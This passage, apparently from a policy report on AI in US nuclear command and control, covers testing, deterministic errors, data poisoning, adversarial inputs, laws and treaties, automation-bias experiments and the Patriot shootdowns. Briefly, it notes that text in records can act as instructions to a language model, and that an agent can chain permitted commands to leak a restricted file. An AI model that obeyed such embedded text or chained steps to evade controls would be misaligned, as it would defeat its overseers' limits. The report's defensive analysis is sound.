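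Strictly, each new version of the classifier needs a new test. Testers can reuse the archive, but if the developers know which tracks the last version got wrong, they may fix those cases without improving the classifier on unfamiliar ones. Annett and Giordano also point out that people can be tempted to skip continued evaluation when a system is meant to speed things up.

Testing tools one at a time also fails to show how one tool handles another's mistakes. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that even minor errors could have disproportionate effects once several AI models are connected. He notes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems. If a warning passes through 20 tools that each fail independently once in 10,000 uses, at least one will fail in about one of every 500 warnings. The 20 tools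 also form 190 pairs in which one tool could mishandle the other's mistakes.

### The same wrong answer every time

Mishra and Reiner consider deterministic systems particularly suitable for nuclear command because they are predictable. Their evidence is thin. They state in the primer that security planners have historically preferred transparent, predictable and verifiable systems, but they cite only a technology company's web page about AI results in general. The statement may well be true, because nuclear command has long relied on written rules.

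But a deterministic tool can be consistently wrong. If a rule requires ten seconds of brightness and a missile burns for only eight, the rule will miss every missile of that type in an attack. Running three copies on separate computers protects against a broken computer but not against this error, because all three copies will give the same wrong answer. A tool that failed at random would detect some of the missiles. However, engineers can reproduce and fix a consistent error once somebody discovers it.

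Determinism also doesn't guarantee that a crew can predict a tool's output. A learned classifier is deterministic too if its parameters are frozen and it uses no random numbers, but real sensors almost never deliver exactly the same reading twice. Suppose it labels a track with a brightness of 71.3 "not a launch" and an otherwise identical track with a brightness of 71.4 "launch". It will repeat both labels if given the same readings, but nobody on the crew could have predicted them.

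Engineers can read the cut-off in a written rule and predict how the rule will treat new inputs. They generally cannot do this with a large learned model, even a deterministic one.

### Corrupted and deceptive inputs

The input gate checks a record's source and form, but it cannot check whether the record is true. A faulty sensor may correctly sign false readings. An intruder may alter the data before the sensor's computer signs them, or an adversary may show a working sensor something misleading. Data poisoning happens earlier, during training, when neither gate applies. Hays adds that allies who share data streams can expose one another to manipulation.

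The result of the 30,000 trials gives little assurance against an adversary, who does not choose inputs at random. Suppose the classifier gets only one kind of track wrong, and that kind makes up one in 10,000 of the tracks it normally receives. An adversary who discovers that kind of track and can reproduce it can make the classifier fail at will. Mishra and Reiner themselves count reliable resistance to adversaries among the technical problems that remain difficult, which makes "tightly defined parameters" less reassuring.

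Lin argues that during the false alarm of November 1979, an AI system combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have judged the attack to be real, because a realistic training tape supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would produce. Recognising the mistake would have required looking beyond the sensor data. This argument is persuasive for a tool that received only NORAD's processed data. However, a fusion tool whose approved inputs also included the direct sensor feeds to Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon could have flagged at once that those feeds showed no launches. The choice of approved inputs therefore matters as much as how strictly the gate enforces it.

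On the panel that TWZ covered, Major General Neuman proposed guarding against corrupted data by having a human make sure that the data are correct. A person looking at the same corrupted data is in no better position than the tool, so this check adds protection only if the person has an independent source, such as a telephone line to the radar station, and enough time to use it.

### A general-purpose model in a narrow job

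Suppose the developers replace the classifier with a large language model and give it a standing instruction to read each track record and answer with one of the three labels and a score. Several of the limits still work equally well. The output gate blocks everything except the 303 valid combinations, the data diode carries data only one way, and a model without permission to send a warning cannot send one. The military can freeze the version if it runs its own copy, but if the supplier hosts the model, the supplier may control the updates.

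The limit on the task changes the most. The original classifier can do nothing else, whereas the language model has many other abilities and only an instruction directs it to this task. Developers can fine-tune the model by training it further on a small set of specialised examples. This can make it better at the task but may not remove its other abilities. SIPRI notes that fine-tuning can change what such a model can do at relatively low cost. Even a small update may therefore require a full retest.

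The limit on inputs is weaker if the records contain ordinary language, such as an operator's comment or a translated message, because some of that text may act as an instruction to the model and change its answer. The gate can still check who sent the record, but it can't reliably separate information from instructions when both are in plain sentences.

Deciding what to test is also harder when the input is text rather than numbers. A track record might contain 12 numbers, and engineers know what each one measures. They can test a low, middle and high value of every number in every combination, which takes 3¹², or 531,441, trials. These trials cover the whole range systematically, though they don't prove that the tool behaves well between the tested values. A 200-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible versions, most of them nonsense. Sentences have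 no obvious low, middle and high values, so testers have to guess which differences matter.

Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same input can pass one test and fail the next. Developers can usually reduce this variation or turn most of it off. Even with the variation, the calculation that led to 30,000 trials gives a limit on the average failure rate, provided the trials resemble real use. Realistic trials are easier to design for a model that receives only track records than for one that answers whatever question an officer types.

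If the model writes a summary instead of choosing a label, the output gate loses most of its value. The gate can enforce a 100-word limit, but it cannot easily check whether the summary has dropped the condition from a warning such as "if the flights continue, we will take countermeasures".

Agents are harder to limit because they can carry out several steps by themselves. If an agent has ten permitted commands and a job takes five steps, there are 100,000 possible sequences. Copying a restricted file into a working folder and sharing that folder with another office may each be harmless alone, but doing both could leak the file. Permissions on single commands do not prevent this. Shanahan expects that enforcing prohibitions on agents will be far harder than directing them towards specific tasks, and considers both kinds of constraint essential.

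*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026) questions whether safety reviews can still assume that new technologies can be adequately tested. It calls for independent, periodic nuclear-system reviews that take AI into account. According to the article, the people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. Neither group could therefore write a good set of tests alone.

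A general-purpose model might have an important advantage over a narrow tool, because it could find connections that the narrow tool was not built to detect. With access to exercise schedules and old training scripts, it could perhaps have matched the apparent attack in 1979 to a test scenario. But it would need a wide range of inputs and a task broad enough to include searching for unexpected connections, which the limits on data and task are meant to restrict. A possible compromise is to run the general-purpose model beside the narrow classifier and allow it only to raise questions for the crew, though these would still take up the crew's time if many were pointless.

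### General-purpose models on US military networks

These models are already common in the American military. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Pentagon set up GenAI.mil, a secure but unclassified AI platform, in December 2025. More than 1.3 million personnel used the platform in its first five months and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, according to *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, an announcement the Defense Department issued under its newer secondary name, the War Department. The announcement does not break the agents down by task.

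In the same announcement, on 1 May 2026, the department said it had reached agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover the security categories Impact Level 6, for data up to the secret level, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reports that it was unclear how the department would use the tools.

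The stated purpose, "lawful operational use", is almost the opposite of a one-task limit because it permits any operational task that the law allows. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reports that the agreements followed a contract dispute between the department and Anthropic, another AI company, over possible ethical constraints on the use of AI in warfare and surveillance. The supplier and the military disagreed about what the limits should be, before any question of how to enforce or test them.

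The announcement does not mention NC3, and approval to handle secret data does not connect a model to every system that contains secrets. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that the use of AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They add that some nuclear work has continued, such as bringing AI into NC3 cybersecurity, which could involve either narrow tools or general-purpose models.

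Other sources are no more specific. US Strategic Command's 2025 statement to Congress referred to opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI and machine learning in the nuclear systems architecture, which implies that much of the work still lay ahead. Lin wrote the same year that it was not publicly known how any country used AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command and control. Hays wrote in January 2026 that the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, which uses AI to connect sensors and weapons, was not formally part of nuclear operations.

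In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with FORGE, missile-warning software that the Space Force accepted that same month and that SciTec advertises as using machine learning. Shanahan may have had newer kinds of AI in mind. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote that AI was already beginning to enter parts of the "nuclear enterprise", but that term also covers the weapons and the systems that deliver them.

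General-purpose models are in service on an unclassified military network, and eight companies have agreements to put theirs on classified networks. No public source appears to identify a general-purpose model inside NC3. The closest documented case is the Air Force's July 2026 request for an AI agent to organise Minuteman III maintenance data, which remains "proposed".

A model can affect nuclear command without being part of it. An intelligence analyst might use one on a classified network to summarise reports, and the summary might later reach officers who advise on nuclear options. *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) argues that the most consequential risks may come from such changes to the information around a decision, not from direct authority over weapons. In 2025, Shanahan had recommended that national security leaders require explicit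 disclosure of any generative AI (AI that produces content such as text) used in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. Without disclosure, an officer who received the summary could have no reason to ask how a model had shaped it.

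## What laws and official policies require

Few official rules address Shanahan's concern about AI-written summaries that reach nuclear advisers from outside NC3. Most of the rules concern the decision to use nuclear weapons, which several governments have promised to leave to people. Governments have written much less about the AI tools that produce warnings, translations or lists of options before that decision.

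At a conference in 2024, General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, took the usual position that AI would enhance decision-making but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*, Cotton also wanted research into the risks of "indirect integration" of AI into nuclear decision-making, where the rules are least developed.

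### Actions critical to "informing and executing"

The broadest American commitment, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, is to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. A posture review sets one administration's policy, and the next can change it without asking Congress. But this commitment outlasted the administration that wrote it. Mishra and Reiner quote the same phrase from Strategic Command's 2025 posture statement, *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* (Cotton, 2025), which Cotton gave to a Senate subcommittee two months after a new president took office.

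The promise covers warning as well as the launch order, but how much of the warning process it covers depends on what counts as "critical". For example, the launch classifier that labels satellite tracks could fall inside or outside the promise, depending on how that word is read.

On a narrow reading, the critical actions are the few points at which a person passes on a judgement, such as an officer's assessment of a track or the briefing to the president. The classifier can then label tracks without anyone's approval, because an officer reviews the result later. On a wide reading, an action is critical if it could change what the president is told. If the crew's display hides every track labelled "not a launch", and one of those tracks is a missile, hiding it was a critical action that a person should have approved.

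The wide reading is hard to reconcile with existing practice. A crew could perhaps approve the rejection of every track, since the Space Force's 6,500 potential missile events a month average about one every seven minutes. But earlier steps discard far more data, and no crew could approve the rejection of every pixel that falls below a threshold. The Pentagon therefore probably means something closer to the narrow reading, though it does not appear to have published a list of the actions it considers critical.

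The phrase also applies poorly to false negatives. If a detector misses a dim missile, no one has an action to approve or refuse.

### What Congress has written

Congress addressed AI in nuclear command in the defence authorisation act for 2025, which became law in December 2024. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* has two parts. The first is a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force, that AI and machine learning offer opportunities to strengthen the security of early warning networks and strategic communications and to make planning more efficient, provided that they do not make critical systems easier to compromise. Early warning appears only in this part, so Congress encouraged AI for early warning and did not restrict it.

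The second part states a policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists three things to protect: the functioning of weapons, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out the president's decisions requires "positive human actions". The last phrase means that a person must act for a launch to happen, so merely giving someone the chance to stop one would not be enough.

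Section 1638 covers some support tools but not those that shape the president's view of an attack, because Congress wrote of "execution" but not of "informing". If a classifier mislabels a track and the president acts on the false warning, all three of the section's safeguards may still be intact. A program that checks whether a launch order is genuine is covered, because its errors would affect one of those safeguards, the validation of communications. The section sets no penalty or deadline and assigns no office to check compliance.

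Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* overstates the strength of the section. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, calls it the country's first policy on AI in NC3 and writes that it ensures human control of the final authorisation. But the posture review came first, and a statement of what "should not" happen does little to ensure that control. Encode correctly notes that the section leaves room for AI in early warning and strategic communications.

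In the act for 2026, Congress addressed military AI more generally. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the act's notable provisions include a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. The framework is not a nuclear standard, but it could matter more than the waiver policy for support tools, because a model can affect a nuclear decision without being part of a weapon.

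The clearest ban so far is in a bill, the draft defense authorization act for 2027, which the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026. It would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. That proposal would have restricted a support tool, since targeting comes before the order to launch.

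Other parts of the draft might indirectly affect support tools. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and return to manual control. The Pentagon would keep a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. NORAD had no such record of false data from its own equipment before June 1980. The Pentagon's testing office would check that systems work against adversaries who adapt, although the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

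The committee's draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, so the committee was not trying to slow adoption. In October 2026 the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still calling for strong safeguards in the final act. The House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still a bill on 8 December, so the launch ban was not yet law.

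### Rules written for weapons

Two older sets of Pentagon rules are binding inside the department, but both concern weapons. Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association notes that this standard has lacked a clear definition. The directive mainly covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action, so a program that only translates a message or labels a track falls outside its main subject.

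"Surety" is the Pentagon's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Its four surety standards require the military to have positive measures to prevent accidents from causing a nuclear explosion, prevent deliberate arming or launch without authority, prevent inadvertent arming or launch, and keep weapons physically secure. The Air Force also requires an independent check of software that could contribute to an unauthorised or inadvertent launch.

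These rules are much more specific than the political promises, and engineers can test systems against them. But a launch that the president orders because of a false warning would meet all four standards and the always/never demands. Surety rules make it very hard for software to launch a missile by itself, but they do little about software that misinforms the president.

### British, French, Chinese and Russian positions

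Britain and France promise to keep people in control of, and involved in, all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. The wording resembles the American promise because the three governments issued it together in 2022, in a paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It has the same weakness, since its scope also depends on which actions count as "critical". In a policy on military AI from the same year, Britain also promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems, wording that leaves room for such use.

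China's best-known commitment dates from 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government published the statement in its own account of the meeting, but they did not sign an agreement. The commitment covers only the decision to use the weapons, so China could build a warning network run entirely by machine learning and still keep it, as long as a person decided whether to launch.

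Participants in the 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop counted political statements of this kind from four of the five major nuclear powers, all except Russia. Russia's published nuclear doctrine gives the president the decision on nuclear use but places no limit on the software used to advise the president.

The three main wordings would apply very differently to the same tools:

| What the program does | Biden–Xi: "the decision to use" | Section 1638 | "Informing and executing" |
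|---|---|---|---|
| Decides to launch | Ruled out | Contrary to policy | Ruled out |
| Checks whether a launch order is genuine | Not covered | Must not weaken validation | Covered |
| Labels satellite tracks | Not covered | Encouraged in general terms | Covered if "critical" |
| Translates a hotline message | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if "critical" |
| Predicts power supply failures | Not covered | Covered only if weapons stop working properly | Probably not covered |

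### The General Assembly's broader demand

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the first UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. In it, the Assembly "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. Because the demand covers whole systems, it applies to sensors, fusion software and message networks as well as the launch decision.

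The Assembly addressed more than the launch itself because it was concerned that AI could distort the information around a decision and shorten the time to respond, and that human biases and the technology's limits could produce misleading outputs. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

The General Assembly's resolution does not define "control" or "oversight". A state could argue that a commander who can switch off a sensor network has oversight of it, even if nobody reviews what the network discards. Although the resolution uses the verb "demands", General Assembly resolutions of this kind create no legal obligation.

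The UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9 for the resolution, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear weapon state voted in favour (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*). The resolution takes note of the Biden–Xi sentence and the British and French promise, so the United States, China, Britain and France all declined to support a text that cites their own commitments. They may have objected to the wider demand, to the emphasis on disarmament, or to the General Assembly having any role in the matter.

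The last of these probably mattered a good deal to the United States. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation attacked a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology", and links the US vote against the nuclear resolution to the same outlook. The United Nations records that the companion resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. It received 49 more votes in favour than the nuclear resolution.

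The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session. At a conference in December 2026, the parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons also called for human control over them, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*. The nuclear powers did not attend.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI at two meetings in autumn 2026. After the first, in September, China published an account in which Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse. This is one government's account of a conversation, not a joint commitment. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) takes its headline phrase from China's position.

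US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed at the November talks in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is one official's spoken account of the talks, not a written text.

If Bessent's account is accurate, the new understanding is broader than the Biden–Xi sentence of 2024 because it covers all military decisions that use AI, including decisions about warning. It is also weaker, because an officer who glances at a program's output and passes it on is "involved" but may not control anything. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The Biden–Xi sentence remains the firmer commitment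 on nuclear use because both governments put it in writing.

### No agreed way to judge a proposal

None of these texts sets a failure rate or a test that an American programme office must meet before adding a machine-learning filter to a warning system. At the workshop in February 2025, about 30 officials and experts knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for assessing such a proposal, or for comparing it with a change that did not involve AI. The Federation of American Scientists overstated this in its summary, which said that no government guidance existed, since the posture review and Section 1638 were already in place. The narrower finding is better supported because those texts set principles but no tests. The workshop was unclassified, so secret guidance may have existed.

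The missing comparison matters because AI may not be the best way to get the same benefit. One aim participants discussed was to give the president more time to decide. If a fusion program would save two minutes but make one extra false alarm a decade more likely, an improved conference line that saves one minute might be the better choice. An office that has to justify only the AI tool may never consider the alternative.

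Little seems to have changed publicly since then. The closest development is the assessment framework in the act for 2026, but that covers military AI in general. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote that governments still lacked the safety and security frameworks to manage AI in nuclear systems. It campaigns for such frameworks, so it has a reason to stress the gap, but no published American standard contradicts its claim.

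Workshop participants saw a good opportunity to set standards because the modernisation of American nuclear command was at an early stage. That opportunity may be shrinking. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, Congress is using the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 to try to protect and accelerate nuclear modernisation, which it does not trust the Pentagon to carry out well.

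### Grading tools by what their errors can do

Graded standards would require more proof for tools whose mistakes are more dangerous. The workshop's participants offered a rough basis for such standards. They thought AI was most useful where the stakes were low and there were clear metrics, real data and human oversight, and riskiest where these conditions were absent.

They then placed early warning among the low-stakes areas, apparently because the software in use there followed written rules. By their own criteria that is doubtful. A warning crew has minutes to review an output, and nobody has recordings of a nuclear attack to test it against. The mistake comes from grading a whole area of work at once. It would be better to grade each tool by what its output can change:

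| Tool and authority | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Failure forecast that can only add inspections | About 300 failure-free trials, for an error rate below 1 in 100 |
| Failure forecast that can cancel inspections | About 30,000 failure-free trials, for an error rate below 1 in 10,000 |
| Launch classifier that adds a label to each track | The same 30,000, plus drills without the tool |
| Launch classifier that hides tracks | Not allowed, because no test can include a real attack |

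The grades are illustrative, but they show that a standard can allow a tool while withholding a particular power from it. Engineers would enforce that limit with the permissions and gates described earlier. A tool would also need a new grade whenever its use changed, even if its code stayed the same.

### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, an independent team periodically examines a country's nuclear and related systems for ways weapons could go off by accident, through a mistake or without authority, rather than approving tools one by one. The United States carried out one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022.

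Isabelle Williams, who wrote the Nuclear Threat Initiative's call for AI-informed reviews in every nuclear-armed state, thinks the usual promise to keep a human in the loop is insufficient because AI is also entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, all of which can shape what leaders believe in a crisis. A review could address this better than a rule that covers only NC3. Reviewers who traced a warning from the president's briefing back to its sources would find any language model summary used along the way, even if the model was not part of the nuclear command system.

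One obvious objection is that a list of every AI tool in nuclear command, with its weaknesses, would be extremely useful to an attacker. Governments can partly solve this by giving independent reviewers security clearances and publishing only a summary, but then the public has to trust that the reviewers were thorough and that somebody acted on their findings. The General Assembly conceded the need for secrecy in its resolution, which asks states to share information on their safeguards voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

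Verification between rivals is harder still. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they can't count software in the same way, and an operator can replace it in seconds. If China let American inspectors check the digital fingerprint of its warning software, they could confirm that one computer held the approved version that day, but not that the same version would run in a crisis or that no other computer fed the same display. A promise of human control is even harder to verify, because an inspector can see the officer and the button but not whether the officer feels free to disagree with the machine.

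The workshop's participants worried that states would assume the worst about one another, for example that a rival had connected its warning sensors directly to its missiles. Publishing policies could help counter such fears, but the same distrust may keep rivals from believing them. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that nuclear powers pursue confidence-building measures and shared terminology before they attempt anything more ambitious. The United States and China could start by agreeing on what "involved" means.

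National fail-safe reviews do not depend on any of this. A government that finds and fixes a fault in its own warning software is safer, even if its rivals never check their own.

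## How a limited tool can still influence a launch decision

A false warning could reach the president even if a fail-safe review finds that every tool in the warning system stays within its operating limits. This could happen because each tool passes on a shorter version of what it received, and the next person in line may not know what was left out.

### One false track in four stages

In this invented case, sunlight reflects off high clouds near a rival's missile field, and a warning satellite records a bright spot that seems to move. The launch classifier described earlier labels the track "launch", with a score of 71 out of 100. Based on the round numbers used for launch detection, about one such alarm in 1,000 is real.

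The label goes to a sensor fusion program without its score, because the program's input format has no field for one. The program directs a radar to the same spot. The radar searches there with a lower detection threshold than usual and picks up a faint echo from a passing satellite. The program combines the two detections, and the crew's display shows one red symbol marked "2 sensors". The detections are not independent, because the first prompted the search that produced the second. If the radar confirms one false alarm in ten, as in the earlier example, the chance that the launch is real is still only about 1 per cent.

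An analyst then uses a summarising tool to turn the display into a line of text: "Probable missile launch, two sensors confirm." An officer with thirty seconds to brief the president shortens this to "We have a confirmed launch."

| Stage | What it passes on | Chance that the launch is real | What would expose the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | "Launch, 71" | 0.1% | The raw track, with the Sun's position at the time |
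| Fused display | A red symbol, "2 sensors" | 1% | The strength of the echo, and a note that the satellite alert had directed the radar |
| Summary | "Probable missile launch, two sensors confirm" | 1% | The original score, and how often past alarms like this were false |
| Briefing | "Confirmed launch" | 1% | Separate answers from the satellite and radar crews |

The satellite crew sees the most evidence but has little say once it passes the warning up, and the president, who has all the authority, sees almost none of that evidence. An officer in between who checks the summary against the display will find that they match, because two sensors did detect something, so to catch the error the officer has to ask why the radar was pointed there.

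A display's design can add urgency as well as remove doubt. In a paper for its 2025 workshop, the Federation of American Scientists contrasts a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected", though both could describe the same observation.

The next tool, which prepares response options, may narrow the choices. If it receives the word "launch", it may list several ways to retaliate but leave out waiting for data from another radar. Annett and Giordano write, without giving measurements, that early decision-support tools in military intelligence have already narrowed the options people perceive before anyone reviews them.

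A launch that the display hides is harder to catch, because nobody further along has anything to question.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine did not alert them (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

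Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used features such as the wings and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each. In most of these rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

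Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 19 per cent for the people least familiar with AI, peaked at 29 per cent for those with moderate familiarity and fell to 22 per cent for the most familiar. Moderate familiarity seems to make people more willing to rely on AI. Some of the AI's advice was correct, so these figures do not measure how often it misled people.

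People who were better at the task were also less likely to switch after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The comparison group was 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer themselves. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimates are about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as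 age and practice scores.

The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of rounds, but these figures may overstate their aversion to AI. Kahn and colleagues say the analysis covers only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet it has 516 rounds, close to the 524 or so expected without that restriction from 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and a four in nine chance of AI advice. This suggests that the restriction was not applied. If the analysis includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

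Cadets switched almost twice as often when the instructions called the adviser thoroughly tested (8.5 per cent, against 4.6). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust. Trusting a tested adviser more would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. Since the label alone changed what cadets did, an official certificate could make a crew more likely to accept a tool's rare mistakes.

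The cadets' advantage may come from their training, but they also volunteered, had better practice scores and took the survey three years after the public did. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, and participants faced no penalty for wrong answers. The AI was also often wrong, which made it much easier to be sceptical. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A good warning tool would be right almost every time, so its crew would get very little practice at doubting it.

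### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode it waits for an operator's approval, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* describes how a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003, killing both crew members. The battery had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the aircraft "in following its self-defence rules of engagement". The rules of engagement did not make the system safe, because they allowed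 it to fire at something it had wrongly classified.

The Tornado's identification equipment had also failed, though its crew apparently had no sign of this. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the British investigation listed Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training as key factors.

After that, commanders wanted to check again before any launch, so batteries kept their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this safeguard failed. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist and hit a US Navy F-18, whose pilot became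 the third person killed.

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in that war, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, points out that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles. Batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and two fatal errors in two million observations would be a rate of one in a million. When real attacks are rare, as they are in nuclear warning, even an error rate that low can make false alarms a large share of all alarms.

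The board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and that weak links to other radars and command centres could leave a battery "very much alone". The operators had little else to check the track against. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that the general in charge of air defence worried about "unwarranted trust in automation". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), years of focusing on ballistic missiles had also left officers less skilled at following other air traffic.

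Hawley, an Army psychologist, had warned in 1992 about over-reliance on Patriot's automatic mode, so he had a reason to emphasise that explanation. But the board independently reached much the same view of the training. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even with a person at the controls.

Unlike Patriot, a nuclear warning system cannot fire anything without further decisions by people. The closest parallel to a Patriot launch is the order for forces to get ready. In June 1980, a false warning led bomber crews to start their engines as a precaution, but a rival that saw this might have taken it for the start of an attack.

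Two events from 2026 are weaker evidence because neither can yet be counted as an AI failure. Agahi uses a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 150 people to illustrate the danger of relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. The US military used AI to find targets in that war, but this does not show what part, if any, AI played in choosing the school. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* discusses a case that was still under investigation, with conflicting reports about whether a Patriot missile or a fighter jet was responsible.

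### Where the saved minutes go

Supporters of AI in nuclear command often say that it will give leaders more time. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop agreed that this would be valuable, but others worried that fast analysis would encourage fast decisions.

Suppose a missile will land in 30 minutes. The warning reaches the president after 10 minutes, and a launch order must go out by minute 22 for land-based missiles to leave their silos in time. That leaves the president 12 minutes to decide. Because the missile's flight time is fixed, software that delivers the warning three minutes sooner gives the president 15 minutes.

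However, ground radars detect a missile later than satellites do, and software cannot change when the missile rises above the radar's horizon. If the radar still reports at minute ten, the president spends the three extra minutes with only the satellite's evidence. That time is useful for assembling advisers, but it also allows a decision before the radar reports. A rule against asking for a decision before the radar reports would solve this, though it would need an exception in case an attack had destroyed the radar. A malfunctioning radar could then be mistaken for a destroyed one, which would seem to justify using the exception.

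Software can save these minutes by doing the same calculations faster, which leaves the warning as reliable as before. But if the crew saves them by skipping its telephone call to the radar station, the president gets three more minutes with a less reliable warning.

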